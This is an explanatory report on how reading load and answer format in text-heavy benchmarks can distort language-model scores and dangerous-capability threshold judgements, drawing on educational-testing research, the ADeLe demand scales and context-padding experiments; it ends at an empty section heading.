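# Whether text-heavy benchmarks distort capability scores and dangerous-capability thresholds for language models

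## How reading and writing enter a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. This report concerns language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, such as those behind chatbots. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. People mostly use the score to learn about an underlying ability, such as mathematical reasoning or knowledge of virology. This is the benchmark's target ability, which psychologists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a construct can't be measured directly the way a person's height can.

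A model cannot show the target ability without also reading the question and producing an answer that the grader accepts. A short calculation may sit inside a page of story, and a chemistry question may require a full written procedure when a single number would have shown the same knowledge. Anything a question requires beyond the target ability is a side demand, called an "auxiliary task demand" in the research literature. The reading load is the amount and difficulty of the text a model must take in, and the answer form is what it must produce, such as a letter, a number, an essay or a working program. A benchmark is text-heavy when its questions need much reading or its scoring needs much written output. Whether such benchmarks distort scores is a technical question for people who rank models and also a safety question, because developers use written tests to judge whether a model has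 dangerous abilities.

Side demands are easy to confuse with difficulty. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) separates the two with an arithmetic test. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Turning the same sums into word problems changes the side demands, even if the arithmetic stays as hard as before. This change can also help the model, for instance when the story is familiar. A test with fewer side demands therefore measures the target ability more purely, but it is not necessarily more lenient. In the paper's experiments, the more demanding ways of asking lowered scores, and smaller models lost the most.

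### Validity, and what counts as irrelevant

The vocabulary for this problem comes from educational testing. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the field's reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. A test can therefore be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, a mathematics benchmark might support the claim that a model can solve school algebra without supporting the claim that it can check an engineer's calculations.

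In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick names two ways the interpretation of a test score can fail. The test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or it may be too broad, so that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). His standard example of the second is a test of subject knowledge with undue reading requirements, which underestimates the knowledge of poor readers and people with limited English. He describes this variance as reliable, meaning that it comes back each time. Making a benchmark longer therefore reduces random error but not the penalty that wordy questions impose on a weak reader.

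Language-model researchers have adopted these ideas, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the definition of construct validity to their benchmarks. Researchers commonly check whether scores on two tests of the same ability rise and fall together (convergent validity), and whether scores on tests of different abilities do so less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 AI benchmarks in both ways. Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks is not enough to show that they measure mathematics, since they could agree because both are wordy. Only a comparison with something like a reading test would reveal this.

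None of this settles which demands are irrelevant, a question Messick calls "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics is a side demand if the test targets mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the target if the test measures what the American mathematics teachers' council called "mathematical power", which includes communication. The test's purpose also matters. If an employer uses a test to predict success in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the reading in the test doesn't harm the prediction and only undermines the claim that the score measures subject knowledge.

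*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues had reported that models match or beat the average person at puzzles where the solver sees one string of letters change and must change a second string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. Both groups accepted that performance fell, but they disagreed over whether counting is part of analogical reasoning or a separate skill that the puzzles happen to require.

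Millière and Rathkopf suggest settling such cases by looking inside the model. If the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes, they count the demand as a side demand. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires knowledge of the model's internal workings that benchmark designers seldom have. The practical alternative is to write down the intended claim before testing and then check whether it includes each requirement.

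### Wordy mathematics tests

Concern about reading load in tests began with schoolchildren, before language models existed. In *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance*, Abedi, Lord and Plummer (1997) analysed the 1990 and 1992 eighth-grade mathematics tests from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American survey of pupils' knowledge. Pupils who mainly spoke another language at home scored lower than those who mostly spoke English, and the link between home language and score was stronger on questions with longer and more complex wording. This correlation suggests that wording affects scores, but does not prove it. Long questions may also contain harder mathematics, and pupils still learning English may have learned less mathematics from lessons taught in it.

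Abedi and Lord then ran an experiment, published in 2001 as *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*. They rewrote released questions from the same national survey in simpler English, keeping the mathematics unchanged, and gave 1,174 eighth-graders tests with original and simplified questions. Pupils scored slightly higher on the simplified wording. The benefit was clearest for pupils in low and average mathematics classes, and English learners and pupils from poorer families also gained more than their classmates.

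The uneven gain makes the design informative. If simpler wording had raised everyone's score, the old wording might have been a barrier for everyone, or the rewrite might have made the mathematics easier, and the scores alone would not show which. If only weak readers gain, easier mathematics becomes a much less likely explanation, since it should help strong readers too. Researchers on test accommodations (changes to a test meant to remove such barriers) call this pattern a differential boost, and they call the prediction that a fair accommodation will produce it the interaction hypothesis. The National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) reviews the research on it for pupils with disabilities and for English learners.

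A later and larger trial, which Sato and colleagues ran in 13 Californian middle schools and published in 2010, gives cleaner numbers. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse summarised it in *WWC Review of the Report “Accommodations for English Language Learner Students”* (2012). The researchers started with 256 existing questions and dropped those with too little language to simplify. They then used expert review, interviews with pupils and a pilot test to narrow the rest to 25 matched pairs of original and simplified questions. They randomly assigned each seventh- or eighth-grader to one version or the other. The analysis covered 4,617 pupils.

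| Group | Average with original wording (of 25) | Average with simpler wording (of 25) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking English learners | 8.40 | 9.16 | 0.76 |
| Other pupils weak in English | 10.23 | 10.69 | 0.46 |
| Pupils proficient in English | 15.59 | 15.63 | 0.04 |

As predicted, the gains in the top two rows are statistically significant and the gain in the bottom row is indistinguishable from zero. Proficient pupils still got more than nine questions wrong on average, so they had plenty of room to improve if the rewrite had made the mathematics easier. The What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial its highest rating, although 27% of the pupils originally assigned were missing from the analysis.

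The effect is also small. English learners trailed proficient pupils by 7.19 questions with the original wording and by 6.47 with the simpler wording, so the rewrite closed about a tenth of the gap. The rest could come from a real difference in mathematics or from language difficulty that the rewrite did not remove, and the trial cannot show how much each contributes.

Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020), in *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, combined 26 studies with 11,069 English learners and found that accommodations of all kinds produced an average gain of 0.16 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores), compared with 0.20 for the English learners in the Californian trial. Results varied widely between studies, and gains were smaller on mathematics and science tests than on reading and history tests. No single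 type of accommodation, including simplified English, had an effect reliably different from zero. The Californian trial shows fairly convincingly that wordy questions can hold scores down, but rewording the questions does not dependably raise them much.

Researchers should not apply these effect sizes to language models, which are trained on far more English than any pupil will ever read, but they can use the same study design. They can build paired rewrites, two versions of a question with the same solution and answer but a different reading load or answer form, and see which models' scores improve from one version to the other.

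### A toy model of a score

A small calculation shows how much damage side demands could do. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if it understands the text, solves the problem and writes the answer in an acceptable form. Then, under an assumption discussed below,

P(correct) = P(read) × P(solve) × P(write).

The formula is a simplification of what Hu and Frank describe in words, that performance combines a model's underlying knowledge with its ability to interpret and carry out the task. Take two invented models:

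| | P(read) | P(solve) | P(write) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 56% |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 47% |

Model B is the better problem-solver but gets the lower score. If every question were replaced with a paired rewrite that both models read perfectly, Model A would rise by about 3 points, to 59%, and Model B would rise by about 16, to 63%, and take the lead. This difference in gains is the differential boost from the school experiments. Fixing only the answer form would still leave A ahead, by 57% to 53%.

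Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that they are independent, so that a model that misread a question would have been as likely as usual to solve it had it read it correctly. This is probably false for real questions. The longest questions in a benchmark may also be the hardest to solve, in which case a model's reading and solving failures fall on the same questions and its score is higher than the product implies. With the same three probabilities, B could score anywhere from 35%, if its failures never overlapped, to 70%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A, which rarely fails at reading or writing, could only score between 53% and 60%. Correcting a model's score therefore requires knowing whether it fails at reading and solving on the same questions, as well as how well it does each. Paired rewrites avoid this problem by changing one demand while holding the mathematics fixed.

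The formula also leaves out lucky guesses and leaked answers, which brings in errors in the other direction.

### Three distortions

Side demands can make a score too low, as in B's fall from 70% to 47%. Messick calls the cause construct-irrelevant difficulty. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers on language models tend to overlook it. Psychologists accept that a person can fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without it. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers almost always apply only the second point to language models, so they doubt that a success shows ability but accept a failure as evidence that the ability is missing.

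A score can also be too high because test-takers can answer correctly without the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. The wording or answer options may contain a clue, or the material may already be familiar, like a reading passage that some pupils know well. The equivalent for a language model is a question that appeared in its training text. Suppose that one in five questions in the toy benchmark reveals its answer and that both models get all of these right. Model A now scores 65%, above its true solving rate of 60%, while B scores 58%, still well below its 70%. The same benchmark can overstate one model's ability and understate another's, so no single correction works for all scores.

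The remaining distortion is a change in how models rank. A side demand that cuts every score by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking. A and B switch places because 93% of A's solutions make it through reading and writing but only 68% of B's do, and B's lead in solving is too small to make up the difference. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar problem in a comparison between people and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

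### Why the direction of an error matters for dangerous abilities

For most benchmarks, a wrong ranking is the most serious of these errors, because people use the scores to choose between models. Tests of dangerous abilities instead compare each model with a fixed capability threshold. This is a stated level of dangerous ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer commits to added safeguards. Ruling out a dangerous ability means concluding from tests that a model is below the threshold, and ruling it in means concluding that the model has reached it. Because the threshold is fixed, even a side demand that affects every model equally can change the outcome.

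A score that is too low can lead a developer to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability it actually has, and to release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the threshold were 50%, for example, model B would be judged safe even though it can solve 70% of the problems. A score that is too high can lead the developer to restrict or delay a model that lacks the ability, which wastes money and useful work but does not release a dangerous model.

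## Listing what each question demands

Before researchers can test whether wordy questions have distorted a score, they have to decide which kinds of reading and writing are part of the ability they want to measure. They then need a record of how much of each kind every question requires.

### Which demands belong

A workable rule is to count a demand as part of the target ability if the real task also makes that demand. The real task is whatever work people want to learn about from the score, so someone has to name that work before applying the rule.

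If a developer uses a model's score on arithmetic word problems to claim that it can calculate, understanding the story is a side demand, because calculation doesn't require a story. If the claim is that the model can handle a shopkeeper's stock problems, turning a description into a calculation is part of the job, and so is ignoring irrelevant details, which are common in a shopkeeper's paperwork.

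Heavy reading usually belongs in a legal exam. Lawyers work with long documents full of cross-references and exceptions, and a test of legal work without them would be too easy. The multiple-choice format doesn't belong, because clients don't give lawyers five answers to choose from. Applying the rule also shows that a multiple-choice exam omits writing, which is part of a lawyer's work, so its score cannot support a claim about drafting.

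A software task with long documentation is harder to judge. Programmers do read documentation as part of their work, but they also search it, run their code and look at the error messages. If a benchmark puts 200 pages of documentation into the prompt and gives the model no search tool and no way to run anything, it sets a task that programmers seldom face. The rule therefore has to cover how much reading there is and what help is available.

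The rule gives little guidance when the target is as general as "reasoning", which is no particular person's job, so designers have to write a definition and defend it. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They found recurring problems in what the benchmarks set out to measure, in the tasks and in the scoring, which weakened the claims designers made from the results. Side demands can enter at any of these three points. A vague definition leaves unclear whether reading is part of the target, a wordy task adds reading, and a scoring rule requires a particular answer format. The paper gives designers eight recommendations, with detailed guidance on following them.

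### How ADeLe rates a question

Identifying an irrelevant demand is of limited use without knowing how large it is. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure demands, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, attention and logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that make a question harder without requiring another ability. A separate measure, unguessability, records how hard it is to get the right answer by chance.

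Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. The researchers wrote a rubric for every scale, with a description of each level and three examples. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make levels comparable across scales, the researchers aimed for each step up to mean about a tenfold drop in the share of people who could meet the demand. They have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on real people.

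The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, apply the rubrics. It received each question with one rubric at a time and reasoned in writing before giving a level. Rating 16,108 questions on 18 scales required 289,944 ratings. People usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole set.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three raters per question. When their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the question until they agreed. They settled the others by majority vote. They measured agreement with r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally consider values above 0.7 good. The human raters averaged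 0.83 before their discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

These figures are good, but the raters also wrote the paper, and outsiders might read the rubrics differently. Agreement also varies between scales, and verbal comprehension, the scale closest to reading difficulty, is one of the less dependable. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with another model, DeepSeek-V3, its agreement with the human ratings was 0.94 for verbal expression and 0.90 for volume, but only 0.76 for verbal comprehension.

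The researchers also trained a simple statistical program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the program scored about 0.84. It scored 0.73 when given only GPT-4o's overall judgement of each question's difficulty. Listing demands separately therefore preserves information that a single difficulty rating loses. The researchers then use the ratings to estimate each model's abilities, but the ratings are useful without that step.

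### The scales for reading and writing

Verbal comprehension covers how hard a text is to understand. In the rubric, the question "Why is the sky blue?" is level 1. Working out why a girl who saw dark clouds took an umbrella is level 2, and noticing that two statements in an employee handbook conflict is level 3. Level 4 includes piecing together a story from several biased narrators, and level 5+ includes a legal document with nested conditions and many cross-references. Technical terms alone do not raise the level, because the knowledge scales already cover them.

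Long questions can also score higher on attention and scan, the scale for finding the needed information among everything else. One of its level 2 examples is a multiple-choice question with four options about who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing. Adding an introductory sentence and four more options moves the question to level 3. Both versions need the same knowledge of boxing, so they are close to a paired rewrite.

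Verbal expression covers the writing a question demands, and raters judge it by the simplest answer that would succeed. Multiple-choice questions are therefore typically at level 1, however long their options are. A short email arranging a meeting is at level 2, clinical notes that connect symptoms with possible causes are at level 3, and a detailed legal brief is at level 4. This rule is sensible because a model may write three paragraphs where one word would do, but it assumes that the rater knows what the grader accepts. If a grader gives more credit to longer explanations, the question demands more writing than its wording suggests.

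Volume is the time that a competent and motivated person would need to read the question and complete the task. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a tenfold range:

| Level | Time to read and complete |
|---|---|
| 0 | Under 1 second |
| 1 | 1 second to 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 to 10 minutes |
| 3 | 10 to 100 minutes |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000 minutes |
| 5+ | Over 1,000 minutes |

Volume combines reading, thinking and writing in one figure. A passage that takes five minutes to read and a ten-word question that takes five minutes to solve are both at level 2, so volume alone does not measure a question's reading load.

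Atypicality addresses the opposite error, a score that is too high because the model has seen the question before. "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0, while adding two particular numbers of 16 and 17 digits is at level 3, because that exact sum is unlikely to appear anywhere else. Wording also affects the level. One level 4 example is a dense question about "neurolinguistic processing models", which the researchers describe as a very sophisticated way of asking which part of the brain lights up when people learn new words. Rewriting a familiar question in dense prose can therefore both add reading load and stop the model from relying on memory, so either change could explain a drop in the score.

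*ADeLe v1.0*, the project's web page, explains that unguessability depends on the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question has two, and a question asking for a day of the week has seven, even if it doesn't list them. Blind guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right and 10% of ten-option questions, although both may require the same knowledge.

### Ten easy sums

Zhou and colleagues use "amalgamation" to mean making a question harder by packing many simple tasks into it. Their example is an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. It is much harder than a single addition but demands no more quantitative reasoning.

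Suppose that a model gets each sum right 95% of the time and that its errors are independent. It gets all ten right with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Someone who saw only the 60% might conclude that the model is bad at addition. A second model that gets each sum right 99% of the time would score 90%, so a 4-point gap on single sums becomes a 30-point gap in the score. Both scores assume that a model's mistakes are independent. If the first model's mistakes all fell on the same few exercises, perhaps because it misread their layout, its score would be closer to 95%.

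The researchers count amalgamation as a cause of underestimated ability, and they are right if the claim is about addition. But in bookkeeping, one wrong entry spoils the balance, so getting ten sums right in a row is part of the task and the 60% is the figure an employer needs.

Amalgamation also makes it harder to measure how reading affects a score. Questions with more steps tend to be longer, so a low score on long questions may come from errors that accumulate across the steps rather than from difficulty with reading. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that adds text without adding steps.

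### What 20 benchmarks demand

The 16,108 questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues chose mainly from papers at AI conferences in 2024. They removed questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the original data, and any that two model judges could not grade consistently.

They then applied two criteria to each benchmark. To be sensitive to an ability, its questions had to average at least level 2 on the relevant scale, with a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the benchmark included a wide range of levels. To be specific, its questions had to average below level 2 on every scale unrelated to its stated purpose. No benchmark did well on both. Six of the 20 were not sensitive to any ability at all. Here are five of the others:

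| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Scales it is sensitive to, with average level |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation knowledge, extraction of patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scan (2.0) |
| LSAT | Analytical reasoning, logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge (2.9), social-science knowledge (2.1) |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning (3.4), learning and abstraction (3.1), identifying relevant information (2.6), attention and scan (2.3) |
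| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | Applied-science knowledge (3.0), natural-science knowledge (2.8) |
| ChemLLMBench | Describing, naming and generating molecules, predicting reactions | Formal-science knowledge (4.0), attention and scan (3.2), spatial reasoning (3.2), identifying relevant information (3.1), verbal comprehension (2.6), quantitative reasoning (2.2) |

MedCalcBench is the most relevant case for reading load. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it measures whether a model can scan its input, rather than purely whether it can do medical calculations. That is too harsh, because the benchmark's stated aims include extracting patient details, and a doctor who calculates a dose or a risk score also has to find the right values in the notes. By the rule above, much of the scanning is part of the target. The researchers translated the benchmark's aims into formal-science knowledge,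 natural-science knowledge and quantitative reasoning, none of which covers scanning. The average attention rating of 2.0 is also right at the threshold, so slightly lower ratings from GPT-4o would have removed attention from the list.

The entry for LSAT, taken from the American law-school admission test, shows a weakness in the criteria. The benchmark is meant to measure reading comprehension, yet verbal comprehension is missing from its list, possibly because its passages are all about equally demanding. If every question in a benchmark were at level 3 for reading, the standard deviation would be zero and the benchmark would fail the sensitivity criterion, despite its heavy reading load. A scale's absence from the list therefore doesn't prove that the demand is low. Anyone checking for side demands should look at the average levels separately from the spread.

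None of the 20 benchmarks is sensitive to verbal expression, including ChemLLMBench, which asks for written descriptions of molecules. The most likely reason is that the questions require little writing, since the rubric places multiple-choice questions and short technical answers at level 1. The researchers contributed to this by leaving out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers, because such tasks are hard to grade automatically. Their finding applies to benchmarks with short, checkable answers and is weak evidence about tests that grade essays or full laboratory procedures.

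Mixing abilities in one benchmark visibly affects scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, a set of mathematics problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. Both have been used to test reasoning. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the model's slightly lower GPQA score to that. An average of the two scores would be a poor measure of either reasoning or scientific knowledge.

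Volume and atypicality are also positively correlated with many of the other demands across the 16,108 questions. Researchers can therefore use the ratings to flag suspect questions, but not to determine how much of a low score is due to reading.

ADeLe also has gaps in coverage. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later discussion of its results, points out that the tests use only text and give models no external tools. ADeLe therefore does not currently cover the software task with searchable documentation.

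### Cheaper measures and a test inside the model

The easiest way to measure reading load is to count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Anyone using the same software gets the same number. But the count treats every token alike, so a page of simple narrative can have the same count as a page of tax law. It also does not distinguish text that the solver needs from padding.

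Readability formulas try to include difficulty. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which researchers developed for human readers, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and higher scores mean easier text. "Photosynthesis requires chlorophyll" gets about −78, which would make it almost unreadable. "If he is not late or she is not ill, do not pay the one who did not work" gets about 103, easier than most children's books, because every word has one syllable. A language model knows the word "photosynthesis" perfectly well, and the string of negations is more likely to cause trouble. The formula measures long words and long sentences, whereas ADeLe's comprehension scale ignores jargon and counts the relationships between ideas. For language models, the second approach is more sensible.

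Benchmark Profiling disables the parts of a model that support a particular ability, reruns a benchmark and measures how far the score falls. A large fall suggests that the model was using that ability. Ratings cannot supply this evidence, because a rater can only judge what a question appears to require, and a model may reach the answer some other way.

The method has its own limitations. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models. The same parts of a model may also support several abilities, so disabling one ability can damage others. Reading is especially hard to test this way because a model that can't read will fail short and long questions alike. A fall in its score shows that the benchmark requires reading, but not that it requires too much. A result for one model also may not apply to another that solves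 the questions differently.

A benchmark designer with limited time could reasonably use both token counts and ADeLe ratings, because token counts capture changes in length that the ratings miss, while the ratings cover kinds of difficulty unrelated to length.

### One question in full

Consider an invented question from a test of whole-number arithmetic:

> The Northgate library opened in 1987 and has three reading rooms. On Monday its staff unpacked 12 boxes, each holding 24 books. Rosa, who has worked there for nine years, found damage in 18 of the books and returned them to the publisher. Her colleagues put the rest on empty shelves that hold 30 books each. How many shelves did they fill? Write a short paragraph that explains to a new colleague how you worked it out.

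The boxes held 288 books, 270 remained after the returns, and these filled nine shelves. A shorter version keeps the same calculation:

> A library unpacks 12 boxes of 24 books, returns 18 of the books and puts the rest on empty shelves that hold 30 each. How many shelves does it fill? Give only the number.

The levels below are illustrative judgements based on ADeLe's scales, not output from GPT-4o.

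| Scale | Long version | Short version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | 2 | 1 | The long version has three irrelevant numbers |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 2 | Both describe a simple sequence of events |
| Verbal expression | 2 | 1 | A short explanation against a single number |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 0 | Familiar procedures are enough |
| Critical thinking | 2 | 2 | The solver applies known operations to a familiar situation |
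| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 1 | It is easy to tell whether one can do the sum |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 1 | The long version has details to rule out |
| Understanding other minds | 1 | 0 | The explanation has to suit a newcomer |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 2 | Three steps with whole numbers |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 1 | The steps have to come in the right order |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 | The arrangement of the shelves doesn't matter |
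| Natural-, social- and applied-science knowledge | 0 on each | 0 on each | None needed |
| Formal-science knowledge | 1 | 1 | Elementary-school arithmetic |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 1 | Boxes, books and shelves |
| Atypicality | 2 | 2 | A common kind of problem with new details |
| Volume | 2 | 1 | A few minutes against less than one |
| Unguessability | Open | Open | Neither version offers options |

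The short version of the question keeps the arithmetic at level 2 but lowers five other demands, none of which belongs in a test of whole-number arithmetic. If the test were for library trainers, the explanation would belong in it, because explaining is part of their job.

The short version has 34 words and the long one has 77, yet both have the same verbal comprehension level. A six-level scale is too coarse to show the difference, but a token count would show it.

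The two versions also differ in reading load and answer form. If a model did better on the short one, a researcher couldn't tell whether the shorter story or the simpler answer had helped. Finding out would take two more versions, one with the long story and a number for an answer, and one with the short story and a written explanation.

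## Testing whether the amount of reading changes the score

To measure how the amount of reading affects the score on the library question, a researcher has to ask for the same answer in both versions. Ending both the long story and the short one with "Give only the number" makes them a paired rewrite for reading load. If a model does better on the short versions over a few hundred such pairs, the extra reading probably caused the difference.

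That conclusion holds only if nothing else changed. Both questions in each pair must have the same numbers, solution steps and answer format. They must also be tested with the same model version, general instructions, grader and limit on reasoning before the answer.

### Four kinds of rewrite

| Rewrite | Applied to the library question | What a change in the score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Put ten pages of unrelated text before it | Length alone affects the model |
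| Irrelevant facts | Add the opening year and Rosa's nine years of service | The model uses facts that the solution doesn't need |
| Harder wording | Pack the boxes, returns and shelves into one sentence with nested clauses | Complex sentences cause errors |
| Simpler wording | Give each fact its own short sentence | The original wording was a barrier |

Padding a question is the easiest method because the question itself stays word for word the same. But only simpler wording reduces the reading that a benchmark already requires. A model that can handle ten extra pages might still misread a badly written question. The experiments on schoolchildren simplified the wording, but the language-model experiments below add text or change its medium, so they are indirect evidence on whether wordy benchmarks lower scores.

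Supposedly irrelevant facts need careful checking, because one that sounds natural can change the answer. If an added sentence said that the staff had set aside 30 of the undamaged books for a school, the library would fill eight shelves instead of nine. *DAGGER* (2026) leaves the original text and solution unchanged, adds facts that fit the people and events already in the story, and keeps only the versions that pass two stages of checking. This produced 3,685 versions of 1,250 Bangla word problems. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tells the model that writes the distracting text to keep the correct answer exactly the same, which helps, but the model may not follow that instruction.

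For a small set of pairs, the surest check is to have two people solve both versions without seeing the official answer and write down their steps. The researcher then drops any pair where the steps differ. This check matters most when the wording has been made harder or simpler, because both changes alter the sentences that state the problem.

### Padding in older models

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the facts needed to solve each problem from the question and put up to about 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and an exercise of their own, in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. They ran the essay test on two small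 open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with blank padding instead of essays.

A model might do worse on long prompts because it can't find the facts. To test this, the researchers asked the two open models to copy out the facts and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With MMLU questions stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 perfectly, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The copying took place in a separate run, so a model could still have overlooked a fact while solving the problem. The researchers did not run this check on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the evidence for the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title comes from two small models.

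The essays might also have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. At 30,000 tokens of blank space, both open models still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums. In a stricter test, the researchers blocked the models from attending to the padding. The models then processed the same words as in the short version, only further apart, and at 30,000 tokens they still lost between 7.9 and 50 points. The researchers connect this loss, which is not a reading difficulty in the ordinary sense, to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models poorly prepared for text at distant positions in a prompt.

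The commercial models' scores mostly dropped less. GPT-4o and Gemini added the variables perfectly at every length. On the school mathematics problems with 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. These results fall outside the paper's headline range for the drops, 13.9% to 85%. The largest drop for a commercial model was Claude's on MMLU, from 82.2% to 14.6%. Blind guessing would get 25%, so Claude had probably stopped giving answers in a form the grader accepted. The results table also has identical figures for Claude on the variable sums and the programming tasks, which looks like a copying error, so the Claude results deserve little weight.

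As a remedy, the researchers propose having the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone, in a fresh prompt. When the original prompt was padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on the school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no padding, so a few points of the gain probably come from the extra step itself. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks with long documents. If a score recovers when the model works from its own notes, a tester can conclude that the model had the ability and that the long prompt lowered its score.

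### Longer prompts, shorter reasoning

Newer models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, and extra text can affect that stage too. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five such models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each model saw the problems alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and two to a prompt. These are the percentages correct:

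| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Two to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.0 |

The drops of 9% to 15% given in the paper's text match the column for two problems in one prompt. That condition adds little reading but doubles the work, much like the exercise with ten sums. The Shakespeare column is the relevant one for reading load, and its drops range from 2.5 to 9.8 points.

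All five models also reasoned less after the Shakespeare. Reasoning fell by 43% for Qwen3.5 and 51% for gpt-oss. The largest drop in the main experiments was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when each question followed an unrelated one in the same chat. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so less reasoning does not always lower accuracy much. Among 30 olympiad problems examined more closely, the losses were mostly on those of medium and high difficulty.

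The reduction was mainly in checking. On a set of easier mathematics problems, with text added to the prompt, another model, Qwen3-32B, used 12% less reasoning to reach its first candidate answer and 36% less between that answer and finishing. To see whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With no added text, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, it did so 46% of the time, although the reasoning up to that point was identical.

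The researchers found no sign that the model had misunderstood the problems. In the toy formula, the extra text seems to have lowered P(solve) but not P(read). A benchmark's reading load can therefore lower scores even when every model reads every question correctly. Telling the models to reason as thoroughly as possible did not remove the effect. With that instruction, gpt-oss wrote more, but its reasoning was still 51% shorter when the Shakespeare was included.

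### Does the effect shrink in newer models?

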